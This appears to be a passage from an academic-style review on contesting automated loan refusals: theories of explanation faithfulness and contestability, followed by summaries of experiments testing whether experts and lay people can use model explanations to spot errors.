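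Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in a common mathematical form and find that each combines three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, and that someone has to complete it by asking what the explanation is for. For refusal notices, they think the purpose gives good grounds for choosing a reference near the pass mark, but it gives conflicting guidance on inputs that act together.

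If a lender reports that its explanations passed a faithfulness test, an auditor should ask what claim was tested and who chose the test. Bordt and colleagues are more sceptical and think that anyone with enough access to test explanations properly would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

The original loan formula avoids this conflict. Once the lender fixes a baseline, the points a named factor accounts for and the points left over always add up to the same total. An explanation that does better on one test therefore also does better on the other, at least among explanations that name the same number of factors.

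### What makes a refusal wrong

Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes how the lender reached its decision. To get the decision reversed, the applicant has to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision by the lender's own standards, assuming that the lender wants to lend to people who will repay.

A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the lender cares about. If the applicant would have repaid, the normatively correct decision was to approve her. Nobody can observe this when she applies, so the lender has to accept some risk. It sets a threshold, τ, for the probability of repayment. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches what her true details warrant at that threshold:

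approve if p(x) > τ, and otherwise refuse

Here x stands for her true details and p(x) for the real probability that someone with those details repays. The lender knows neither for certain, so it decides using the details on file and a model's estimate of the probability. An error in either can make the decision wrong.

Suppose a lender requires at least an 80% chance of repayment, and 60% of people with the applicant's true details repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. If instead 85% of people with her true details repay, refusing her is epistemically incorrect, even if she would have lost her job the next month and defaulted.

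Freiesleben and colleagues then set out four levels of contestability, according to what someone can show about a decision.

| Level | What it means for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid. |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true details warranted approval at the lender's threshold. |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some set of details close to hers. |
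| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some set of details close to hers, perhaps without changing any decision. |

Only the top two levels give grounds for reversing her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, when the records are accurate, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which in turn implies somewhere inaccuracy. The reverse implications do not hold. The top level is not part of this chain, because a refusal can be normatively wrong but epistemically right, as in the example.

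### Why a strange explanation proves little

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people can find faults in a model by comparing an explanation of it with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such comparisons. For each, they assume the intuition is sound and ask what follows if the explanation conflicts with it.

Their first intuition is continuity, meaning that people with nearly identical details should get the same decision. They trained a large decision tree on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records and searched for counterfactuals. The model refused one applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382, with nothing else changed. It is hard to think of a good reason for this difference. If both applications deserve the same answer, the model got one of them wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The refusal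 could have been right and the approval at 1,382 the mistake.

The next intuition is monotonicity, for instance that a higher income should never lower someone's chance of approval. LIME can reveal a conflict with this intuition by giving income a negative weight. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if LIME's simple model fits the black box closely enough, the black box's estimate must be wrong somewhere near the applicant. But a wrong estimate need not produce a wrong decision. In their counterexample, people differ only on a financial measure from 0 to 1, and the true probability of repayment equals that measure. In the upper half, the black box's estimate wrongly falls as the measure rises, from 100% at 0.5 to zero at 1. The threshold for approval is 50%. A person at 0.6 has a true probability of 60% and an estimate of 80%. LIME correctly shows that the estimate falls as her finances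 improve, which is absurd, but the black box still makes the right decision about her and everyone within 0.1 of her.

The last comparison uses Anchors, a method that looks for a short rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar cases. In the credit data, a smaller tree refused all 83 training applicants who had certain current-account statuses and loans longer than 31.5 months. Suppose an experienced lender believes that people with long loans and enough savings should get credit. Ten people in the data fit both the tree's rule and the lender's. If the lender is right, the tree is wrong about those ten, but the applicant whose decision is being explained may not be one of them.

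This last result needs a qualification, because Freiesleben and colleagues word the theorem so that the sound rule applies to the applicant herself. If it does, and it really is enough to justify approval, then her refusal is wrong and she can say so without an Anchor. In their counterexample the rule covers only some of her neighbours, and the theorem makes most sense read that way. Their broader point holds even if the rule does apply to her, because the explanation then adds nothing to what the rule already shows.

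Odd explanations can still be useful, even though the proofs show that these inferences can fail. Someone reviewing the German model would want to know that asking for 38 more changes the answer. But most models are wrong somewhere, so if one refused applicant demands a reversal on this basis, many others could make the same argument.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues think that other kinds of evidence should persuade a lender to reverse its decision, including disagreement among equally good models. When a lender fits a model, it makes some choices for good reasons and others arbitrarily, such as the random number that starts the fitting process. Suppose it repeats the process 100 times, changing only the arbitrary choices, and gets 100 models that predict about equally well. If 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve her, a model drawn at random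 has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her, because 70 are wrong if she deserves approval and 30 are wrong if she deserves refusal.

That figure describes the lender's procedure before anyone knows which model it will use. It does not mean that this refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If she deserves refusal, the 30 models that would have approved her are the mistaken ones, and the lender didn't use any of them. The disagreement shows that the lender's evidence doesn't settle her case and that an arbitrary choice of model decided it. This is a good reason to have a person look at her application. Whether it is enough to reverse the refusal depends on who should get the benefit of the doubt, which the theorem doesn't determine. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the lender to sample the models randomly and without regard to the applicant's details, so that neither side can search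 for models that favour it.

The applicant has a much stronger case when the input data are wrong. In the earlier example, correcting the two errors in her file turns her refusal into a pass. If the model itself is epistemically correct, as the theorem assumes, this change proves that the original decision was wrong. The lender could reject that assumption only by disowning the model it used to refuse her. To make this argument, she would need to see her record and be able to run the model on the corrected figures. A published formula lets her run the model but doesn't give her access to the record.

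The remaining kind of evidence is a fact the model never considered. Suppose the applicant has paid rent on time for ten years, and her rent was always higher than the loan instalment would be. The formula doesn't include rent. Perhaps 60% of people with her score repay, but 85% of those with her score and a similar rent record do. If approval requires an 80% chance of repayment, the fuller evidence supports approving her. In philosophy, the principle of total evidence holds that beliefs should rest on everything one knows, and Freiesleben and colleagues apply it to decisions of this kind.

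That 85% is hard to find. The lender has no model that includes rent, so the applicant has to argue for the figure, and the two sides end up negotiating it. She will also submit only facts that help her, while the principle covers unfavourable facts as well.

According to the theorem that supports this kind of evidence, using more information never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, but the proof works only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender with a threshold of 80% has 200 applicants with identical records, of whom 164 (82%) would repay. It approves them all and makes 36 mistakes. If rent records then divide the applicants into 100 people with an 85% chance of repaying and 100 with a 79% chance, the lender refuses the second group. It now makes 15 mistakes among those it approves and 79 among those it refuses, 94 in all.

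The lender has still gained by its own standards. A threshold of 80% treats one default as four times as costly as one lost good customer, and by that weighting the cost of the lender's mistakes falls from 144 to 139. More information reliably serves the lender's aims, which supports the argument that a lender should consider what applicants send it. But more information does not guarantee that the lender will wrongly refuse fewer people.

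### Enough for a review

Freiesleben and colleagues mostly ask what should reverse a decision, while Huang and Grote only require an explanation to justify a review. The strange German counterfactual might well meet that lower standard, so the two papers disagree less than they first seem to.

Huang and Grote also discuss discrimination, where a counterfactual can prove something important on its own. If a lender rejected a woman but would have approved a man with exactly the same record, its decision depended on her sex. She doesn't have to show that she would have repaid the loan to prove this. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so their results about explanations and prediction errors don't count against using counterfactuals this way.

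A single counterfactual may miss discrimination that depends on race and sex together. In other cases, a true counterfactual is only the start of an argument. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was repeatedly rejected by employers that used personality tests. His case required that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and had little bearing on the work.

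Expertise also matters when a sound general pattern doesn't fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that gives a man a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but he has thalassaemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his thalassaemia is a neglected fact. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" could lead him to notice the omission if he knew enough about diet, anaemia and his own illness to see the connection.

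A counterfactual exposes wrong data largely by luck. The loan applicant would learn that her record wrongly lists a missed payment only if the lender happened to send her a counterfactual that mentioned it. Huang and Grote propose showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct, which would also meet one of Freiesleben and colleagues' demands.

For other errors, Huang and Grote would let applicants ask the model their own "what if" questions, so that the lender no longer chooses which counterfactuals applicants see. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same. The number of questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Applicants might waste their few questions, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and domain knowledge help choose them. They don't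 say how much a lender should have to spend on this.

### What an open model leaves unsettled

A published formula removes several of these obstacles. The applicant can calculate her score for as many different inputs as she likes, so nobody can hide an inconvenient counterfactual from her. An auditor can check any precise claim about how the score was calculated. For these reasons, Bordt and colleagues favour interpretable models, or others with similar constraints, wherever society is unwilling to leave the deployer any discretion.

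A model's formula does not show whether its weights are right. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared generalized additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results, so a person can read the effect of each input from a graph. They fitted several models to records of defendants in Florida. The models were about equally accurate, but one suggested there was no racial bias in the data and another suggested there was a lot. The models also differed on whether risk rose with length of stay.

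Each graph described its own model accurately, but readers could not rely on it to describe the defendants. Chang and colleagues explain that a model built to use few inputs can show no effect for race because other inputs, such as postcode, already carry information about race. Such a model looks simpler and fairer. In the Florida data, its overall error was only about 0.5% higher than a model with more inputs, but its error for Asian defendants was about 6% higher, an uncertain figure because there were only 31 of them. In a second dataset, on incomes, the simpler model also did worst for some of the smallest groups.

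Equally good interpretable models can therefore disagree about an applicant, and that disagreement could help her under Freiesleben and colleagues' first kind of evidence. But she has only the formula the lender published. To find the other models, someone would need the repayment records the lender used to fit that formula.

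## Experiments with experts who read explanations

The argument from expert interpretation assumes that experts can interpret a model for people who cannot do so themselves. Researchers have tested this assumption on data scientists, clinicians and lawyers. A data scientist should know what a SHAP value measures. A clinician or a loan officer should know their field well enough to tell whether a pattern in the model makes sense. A lawyer should know whether that pattern gives the affected person grounds for complaint. A refused applicant might need all three kinds of expertise, but researchers have mostly tested them one at a time.

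### Data scientists and planted faults

The founding study, *Interpreting Interpretability* by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), tested experts in machine learning. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into 1994 US census data, trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company examine the results.

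Six of the 11 participants used a generalized additive model, which is interpretable. The other five used SHAP charts of a black-box model that was about equally accurate. Everyone got a printed tutorial. The researchers asked a question about each problem and marked the answers generously, counting a problem as found if the answer expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by (out of 11) |
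|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels with the same meaning | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, once in words and once as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly working hours into four arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model built on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
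| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The last two problems require only general caution. On the four faults in the data itself, participants succeeded 11 of a possible 44 times, even though each question pointed them to the right input. On average, they still rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

The most informative fault involved age and made the model's predictions spike at 38. One participant noticed the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart correctly showed that the model favoured people aged 38, but the participant mistook this for a fact about income.

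The same participant called the tool "very transparent" and trusted it more for that reason. Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One thought that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool displayed them for a reason. Two people instead lost faith in their tool, one of them because it was unclear how SHAP calculated its values.

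Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, who saw the same kinds of chart but could not explore the data themselves. The survey asked what the score on each chart represented. Only 5.6% answered accurately for charts that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% for each of the other two types. About half did not understand the charts at all, and many of these people thought the scores were the model's predictions. The test is demanding, because people can compare the lengths of bars without being able to define the units. But an expert needs that definition to tell a refused applicant what "−7 for income" means.

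The researchers showed some respondents charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model but rated it just as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it was more ready than not.

People who used the interpretable model read the charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP, and the rearranged charts made them more sceptical of the model. This gives some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models. More experienced respondents also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. But experience didn't guarantee that respondents would notice problems. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while one with four years' experience saw no red flags in rearranged charts.

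### Ready-made charts and quick answers

The first study had no comparison group working without the tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They recruited 119 practitioners, with an average of just over three years' experience in machine learning, and gave them the census data with two of the faults left in. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income. One group had an ordinary coding set-up and had to find or write code for most of the charts it wanted. The others had ready-made charts or interactive tools from Microsoft or Google.

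| What participants used | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding set-up | 19.7 | 59% |
| Charts of an interpretable model | 3.9 | 44% |
| SHAP charts of a black-box model | 4.6 | 42% |
| Interactive tool with an interpretable model | 3.3 | 41% |
| Interactive tool with a black-box model | 4.6 | 42% |

The scores in the bottom four rows are worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40% on average. Participants instead favoured options that looked plausible, many of which were wrong. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, people's tendency to settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of considering everything. Experience with machine learning did not prevent it, although people who had spent more time with such tools were slightly less likely to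 choose the wrong answer that a chart made most obvious. Less confident participants tended to be more accurate.

People in the comparison group could also get explanations, by making their own charts or clicking on hints that supplied some of the material the other groups were given. For one question, the hint contained a chart that the other groups saw straight away. Members of the comparison group used about three hints each, twice as many as people with ready-made charts. So the experiment mainly compared explanations that people received with explanations they had to work for. Those who had to work for them read more documentation, wrote more code and did better. All participants received the same $25 gift card however well they did, so they had little reason to spend longer on the task.

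### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians may not need to know how an explanation method works if they can see that a model is looking at the wrong thing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this ability in 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

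The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

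Without help, participants were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps might have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered up to about two-thirds of the loss.

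The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. But Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A clinician who knows that pneumonia affects the lungs may not realise that a bright patch on a bone means the model is relying on the bone.

More recent evidence is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rates only eight of the studies it covers (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement.

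Other studies tested how well professionals resist wrong advice in general. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review from 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced group fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were 62.5% accurate when a support system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested the wrong one, and their confidence did not reflect whether the system was right.

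Some results favour explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who also got explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones, which is what regulators want explanations to achieve. According to the review, results depend partly on how relevant an explanation is and how well it fits clinical reasoning, so heatmaps may be a poor test of explanations in general.

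Studies that use only correct advice are much weaker evidence. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the improvement named in its title, but it included only cases in which the advice was right, so an explanation that merely made people more likely to follow advice would have improved accuracy just as well.

### Lawyers and a refused loan

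*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts whether common explanations of a credit decision would satisfy the GDPR. The researchers approached about 30 specialists in how that law applies to automated decisions, and obtained nine usable questionnaires and six interviews of about half an hour each. Most participants were academics, as far as the researchers could tell from the interviews, but the researchers did not know the questionnaire respondents' backgrounds.

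Participants played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that had used a black-box model to refuse a loan. They all saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole, plus two of three explanations of the refusal: another SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule. The rule placed the applicant in the "bad credit class" because the checking account was at most 0.16, the loan amount at most 0.06, the instalment above 0.56, the assets above 0.28 and the savings at most 0.33. A second rule would put the applicant in the good class if the checking-account figure were above 0.50 and everything else stayed the same.

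The rule does not define what a checking account value of 0.16 means. In the counterfactual table, the applicant had no checking account and wanted to borrow 1,282 euros, so the rule's figures were evidently on a different scale. The table was easier to read but just as strange. According to one of its counterfactuals, the bank would have approved the applicant if they had had an overdrawn account instead of no account, and three or more dependants instead of two or fewer.

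Only four people assessed the rule, and their opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible". All four found its presentation unclear, especially about what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed in a way the rule didn't mention. The chart of the whole model did worst, because it contained nothing about the individual. One participant would have needed "additional training" to interpret it. An interviewee found the explanations hard to follow despite having "read a paper or two" on the subject.

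Participants thought an affected person would need plain text with or instead of the charts, information about her own case, and the reasons for the decision. In two interviews, experts argued, much as Górski does, that the bank should add a justification. One observed that most of the explanations lacked the kinds of argument a person would want to make.

State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. A small majority of those who assessed the counterfactual table thought it would let a customer contest the decision, but the table did worse as a way to check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One participant pointed out that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". Another said that a lawyer's main concern would be an efficient procedure, however understandable the rules were. Both remarks count against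 the assumption that people must understand a model before they can hold anyone to account, and support the other objection, that accountability depends on having someone to complain to.

Nine people cannot represent the legal profession, and State and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. The rule was also badly presented, and more of the lawyers might have understood it with the wording "you have no checking account" instead of "0.16". The study also did not test whether lawyers could spot a wrong decision. Participants assessed both a correct refusal and a mistaken one, and their answers about the two hardly differed.

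### Experts with time and data

The best evidence that experts can find faults comes from people working on real models. Researchers found the asthma error in the pneumonia model because they could read an interpretable model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in more detail. A physician on the research team had trained a generalized additive model on the records of 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician went through the model's curves on a video call with three other researchers, using a tool that let them edit the curves.

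The temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F (35.6°C), so the model predicted greater risk for a child at that temperature than for a colder child at 95°F. The physician knew of no physiological reason for this and smoothed the peak away. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip because a doctor using the model might think a child in that range was healthier than he was.

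The physician also recognised that one odd pattern was correct. The model assigned the lowest risk to a breathing rate below the middle of the official normal range, which makes sense because healthy people usually breathe at the slower end of that range.

The peak at 96°F is much like the spike at age 38 that most of the 11 participants in the 2020 study accepted. The physician knew what the curve should look like, understood where the data came from, and had colleagues to discuss it with. However, this was a demonstration by the people who built the editing tool, not a trial. Nobody had planted the faults, so there is no way to count the ones that went unnoticed.

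Working with colleagues is also closer to normal practice than the experiments were. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including banks and healthcare firms. They found that interpreting a model often involves several people in different roles, who compare their understanding of it from planning until after release. A data scientist who overlooks three labels for federal employees while working alone might learn about them from a colleague who knows the records.

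These short experiments may underestimate experts who have weeks to investigate, the original data and a reason to care about the result. The 11 data scientists were mostly unfamiliar with the census data, and the clinicians could not examine their patients or ask how the developers had trained the model. Their mistakes had no consequences for anyone. The experiments could also overestimate experts at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links excessive reliance on AI partly to time pressure, and a busy hospital doctor may have less time for each heatmap than a volunteer in a study.

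None of the participants in these experiments was working for an affected person. The data scientists judged whether a model was ready for use, and the lawyers advised the bank. Clinicians owe a duty to their patients, but the patients were only case descriptions. A better test of the expert intermediary would give a lawyer and a statistician a refused loan applicant's file, access to the lender's model and several days to tell whether the refusal was wrong. Lawsuits come closest to this, because experts work for one side and can sometimes get access to a system through the court.

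## Experiments with lay readers

Few people who are refused a loan have a statistician or a lawyer to help them, so most read the lender's explanation on their own. Researchers have run some good experiments on what lay readers can do with explanations, but most new explanation methods are never tested this way.

### How often anyone tests an explanation

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm that 128 of them, or 0.7%, included a study with people.

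The search first collected papers with a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract, then kept only those that also had "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The team checked the remaining 253 papers by hand. Sixteen were off topic, and another 109 included no tests of their methods on people.

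The second stage must have missed many studies, because it did not look for "user study" or "participants". For example, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested 3,800 people, but its abstract contains none of the phrases on the list. The search also left out workshop papers and anything not in English. But some of the 18,254 papers had no need to test lay readers, such as those in which scientists use explanations to make discoveries that other experts can check.

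The 0.7% figure is therefore probably too low. But Suh and colleagues point out that even ten times as many studies would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested a method on users. That share may be a better guide to well-known work, but it is still small for a field meant to help people understand AI.

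Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked people whether they found an explanation explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how well 199 people recruited online understood an algorithm by asking them what it would decide. About 70% of the participants said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Like the lender's formula, it was a weighted sum, but with far more inputs.

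Participants answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more, or how the algorithm would classify a particular person. Most people would guess that better grades help even without understanding the algorithm, so the researchers hid the names of three inputs and asked what effect each one had.

A control group saw only a list of the inputs. Everyone else saw one of four displays. Some used a bar chart to show how the weighted inputs added up to the decision, while others hid this calculation. Some were interactive, so people could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. The rest let people browse a fixed set of applicants.

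| What participants saw | Average correct answers (out of 12) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples, workings shown | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 11.9 |

On average, interaction added about two correct answers and showing the workings added about one. People who could experiment with a model whose workings were hidden did better than people who could see the workings but not experiment. This supports Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants ask a model their own "what if" questions. But experimenting took people much longer, and even with the best display they got more than a third of the answers wrong.

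People were also poor judges of their own understanding. The control group had seen only a list of inputs, yet rated its understanding at 4.7 out of 7. Participants with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. Those with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly than those without.

These results count somewhat against the objection that even a simple model needs an expert. If technical skill were essential, people with more of it should have done better. But Cheng and colleagues measured technical skill by asking about programming and familiarity with things like spam filters, which is not the same as training in statistics. They also asked participants to predict what the algorithm would do, not to find a wrong decision, which is harder.

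A smaller study also favours interaction. In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) built an interactive display around a causal model, and report that 18 people without expertise easily understood how it worked. This shows that such a display can work, but the study was too small to show how well it would work for the public.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people use it well. They chose a familiar task, estimating apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants. A comparison group had no model, and everyone else saw one of four versions, which used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with the weights either visible or hidden.

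All four versions predicted the same price for any given apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. Every participant could also see all eight facts about each apartment. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its weights hidden. They would have done better by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

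The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, were less likely to correct these prices than people who didn't, although seeing the weights might be expected to help them notice the problem. The result was much the same in a second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

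Two more experiments suggest that the weights distracted people. In one, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, showing the weights made almost no difference for participants who saw a note pointing out that the apartments were unusual. An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments found that people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting what the model would do.

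So a published formula could draw an applicant's attention away from her own file. A lender could reduce this risk by asking her to check the facts it holds about her, much as Huang and Grote suggest, before showing her how it used them. A lender would find it harder to copy the note about unusual apartments, because the researchers knew in advance where the model was wrong, and a lender that knew which of its refusals were wrong could reverse them.

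A loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) produced a more hopeful result. In it, 288 people acted as loan officers and each decided eight applications. One group worked without AI, one saw an AI system's recommendations without explanation, and four saw the recommendations with one type of explanation each: similar past cases, a SHAP chart, a rule or a set of counterfactuals. To test whether people would rely on the system too much, the researchers told them it was 83% accurate but chose loans on which it was right only five times out of eight.

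In Cau and Spano's experiment, people given counterfactual explanations rated them harder to understand than people given SHAP charts rated theirs, but comprehension itself wasn't tested. The counterfactual group's decisions were, if anything, better. Their odds of being correct were about 1.5 times as high, although this difference missed the strict statistical threshold that Cau and Spano had set.

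A follow-up analysis suggests that the benefit came from loans the system got wrong. Going by the figures, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision on those loans by about 2.4, but made almost no difference on loans the system got right. A useful explanation should have this effect, but the result needs repeating because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations and the effect was not one of the experiment's original hypotheses.

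The system's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation did. When the stated confidence was high, the odds that a participant would agree with the system were about 3.4 times as great. In two of the eight cases, the system was confident and wrong.

### Learning from results

People may learn more about a model from its track record than from its workings. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024). The 1,511 participants predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date, saw the AI's prediction, and could then revise their own.

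The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's answer:

weight of advice = (revised prediction − first prediction) ÷ (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the AI and 1 if they adopt its estimate.

Some participants also learned which inputs affected the model's predictions in general, and others which affected its prediction for the couple in question. Neither kind of explanation reliably increased trust. Learning afterwards what the couple had decided had a larger and more consistent effect on trust, although neither the explanations nor this feedback improved people's own predictions much. After following advice that turned out to be bad, people often went against the AI in later cases, even though it was generally better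 at the task than they were.

Someone refused a loan cannot learn this way, because she never finds out whether she would have repaid it and usually sees only one decision. Published error rates could give her some of this information, which is another argument for the error profiles that Cofone and Strandburg propose.

Knowledge of the subject may also affect whether explanations help. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which none of four kinds of explanation helped people who knew little about the subject judge when to trust a model. Two of the four modestly helped people who knew more. The objection about expertise might therefore be right for subjects few people know well, such as medical scans, but too pessimistic for familiar ones, such as household budgets.

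### Planning what to do after a refusal

A rejected applicant may care more about getting accepted next time than about understanding the model. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested which explanations help with this. Participants acted as career advisers to students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars. Participants could choose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a timetable covering three semesters. They were asked to get each student accepted as soon as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent.

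Each rejection letter contained either a counterfactual, which listed star ratings that would have got the student accepted, or reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. The decision formula did not include the timetable. In half of the tasks, the courses the explanation pointed to fitted into two semesters. In the other half they took three, although a different choice of courses would have taken only two.

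The first experiment analysed the answers of 100 people, each of whom saw both kinds of explanation.

| Result | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Second application accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters needed when the timetable suited the explanation | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters needed when it did not | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this kind of explanation | 74% | 26% |

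The acceptance rates were about the same, but when the timetable caused problems, reason codes led to much faster plans. Every successful plan took either two or three semesters. Plans based on counterfactuals averaged 2.90, so about nine in ten took three semesters, compared with about half of those based on reason codes. Most people followed the counterfactual closely even when it was slow. The reason codes did not prescribe a route, so people were more willing to look for alternatives.

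Something similar could happen to the loan applicant. Telling her "You would have passed with an income of 64,000 euros" doesn't help if she cares for a child and cannot work more hours. It also leaves out that she would need less income if she cleared her missed payment.

But the reason codes in this experiment were more informative than those in most refusal letters. They ranked skills by their weight in the formula, so they disclosed part of the model, whereas lenders usually cite something on which the applicant fell short. "Debt too high" could still mislead the loan applicant, who would be refused even if she paid off everything she owes. Participants had also practised on two students and learned whether their plans worked, which a real applicant may find out only by applying again.

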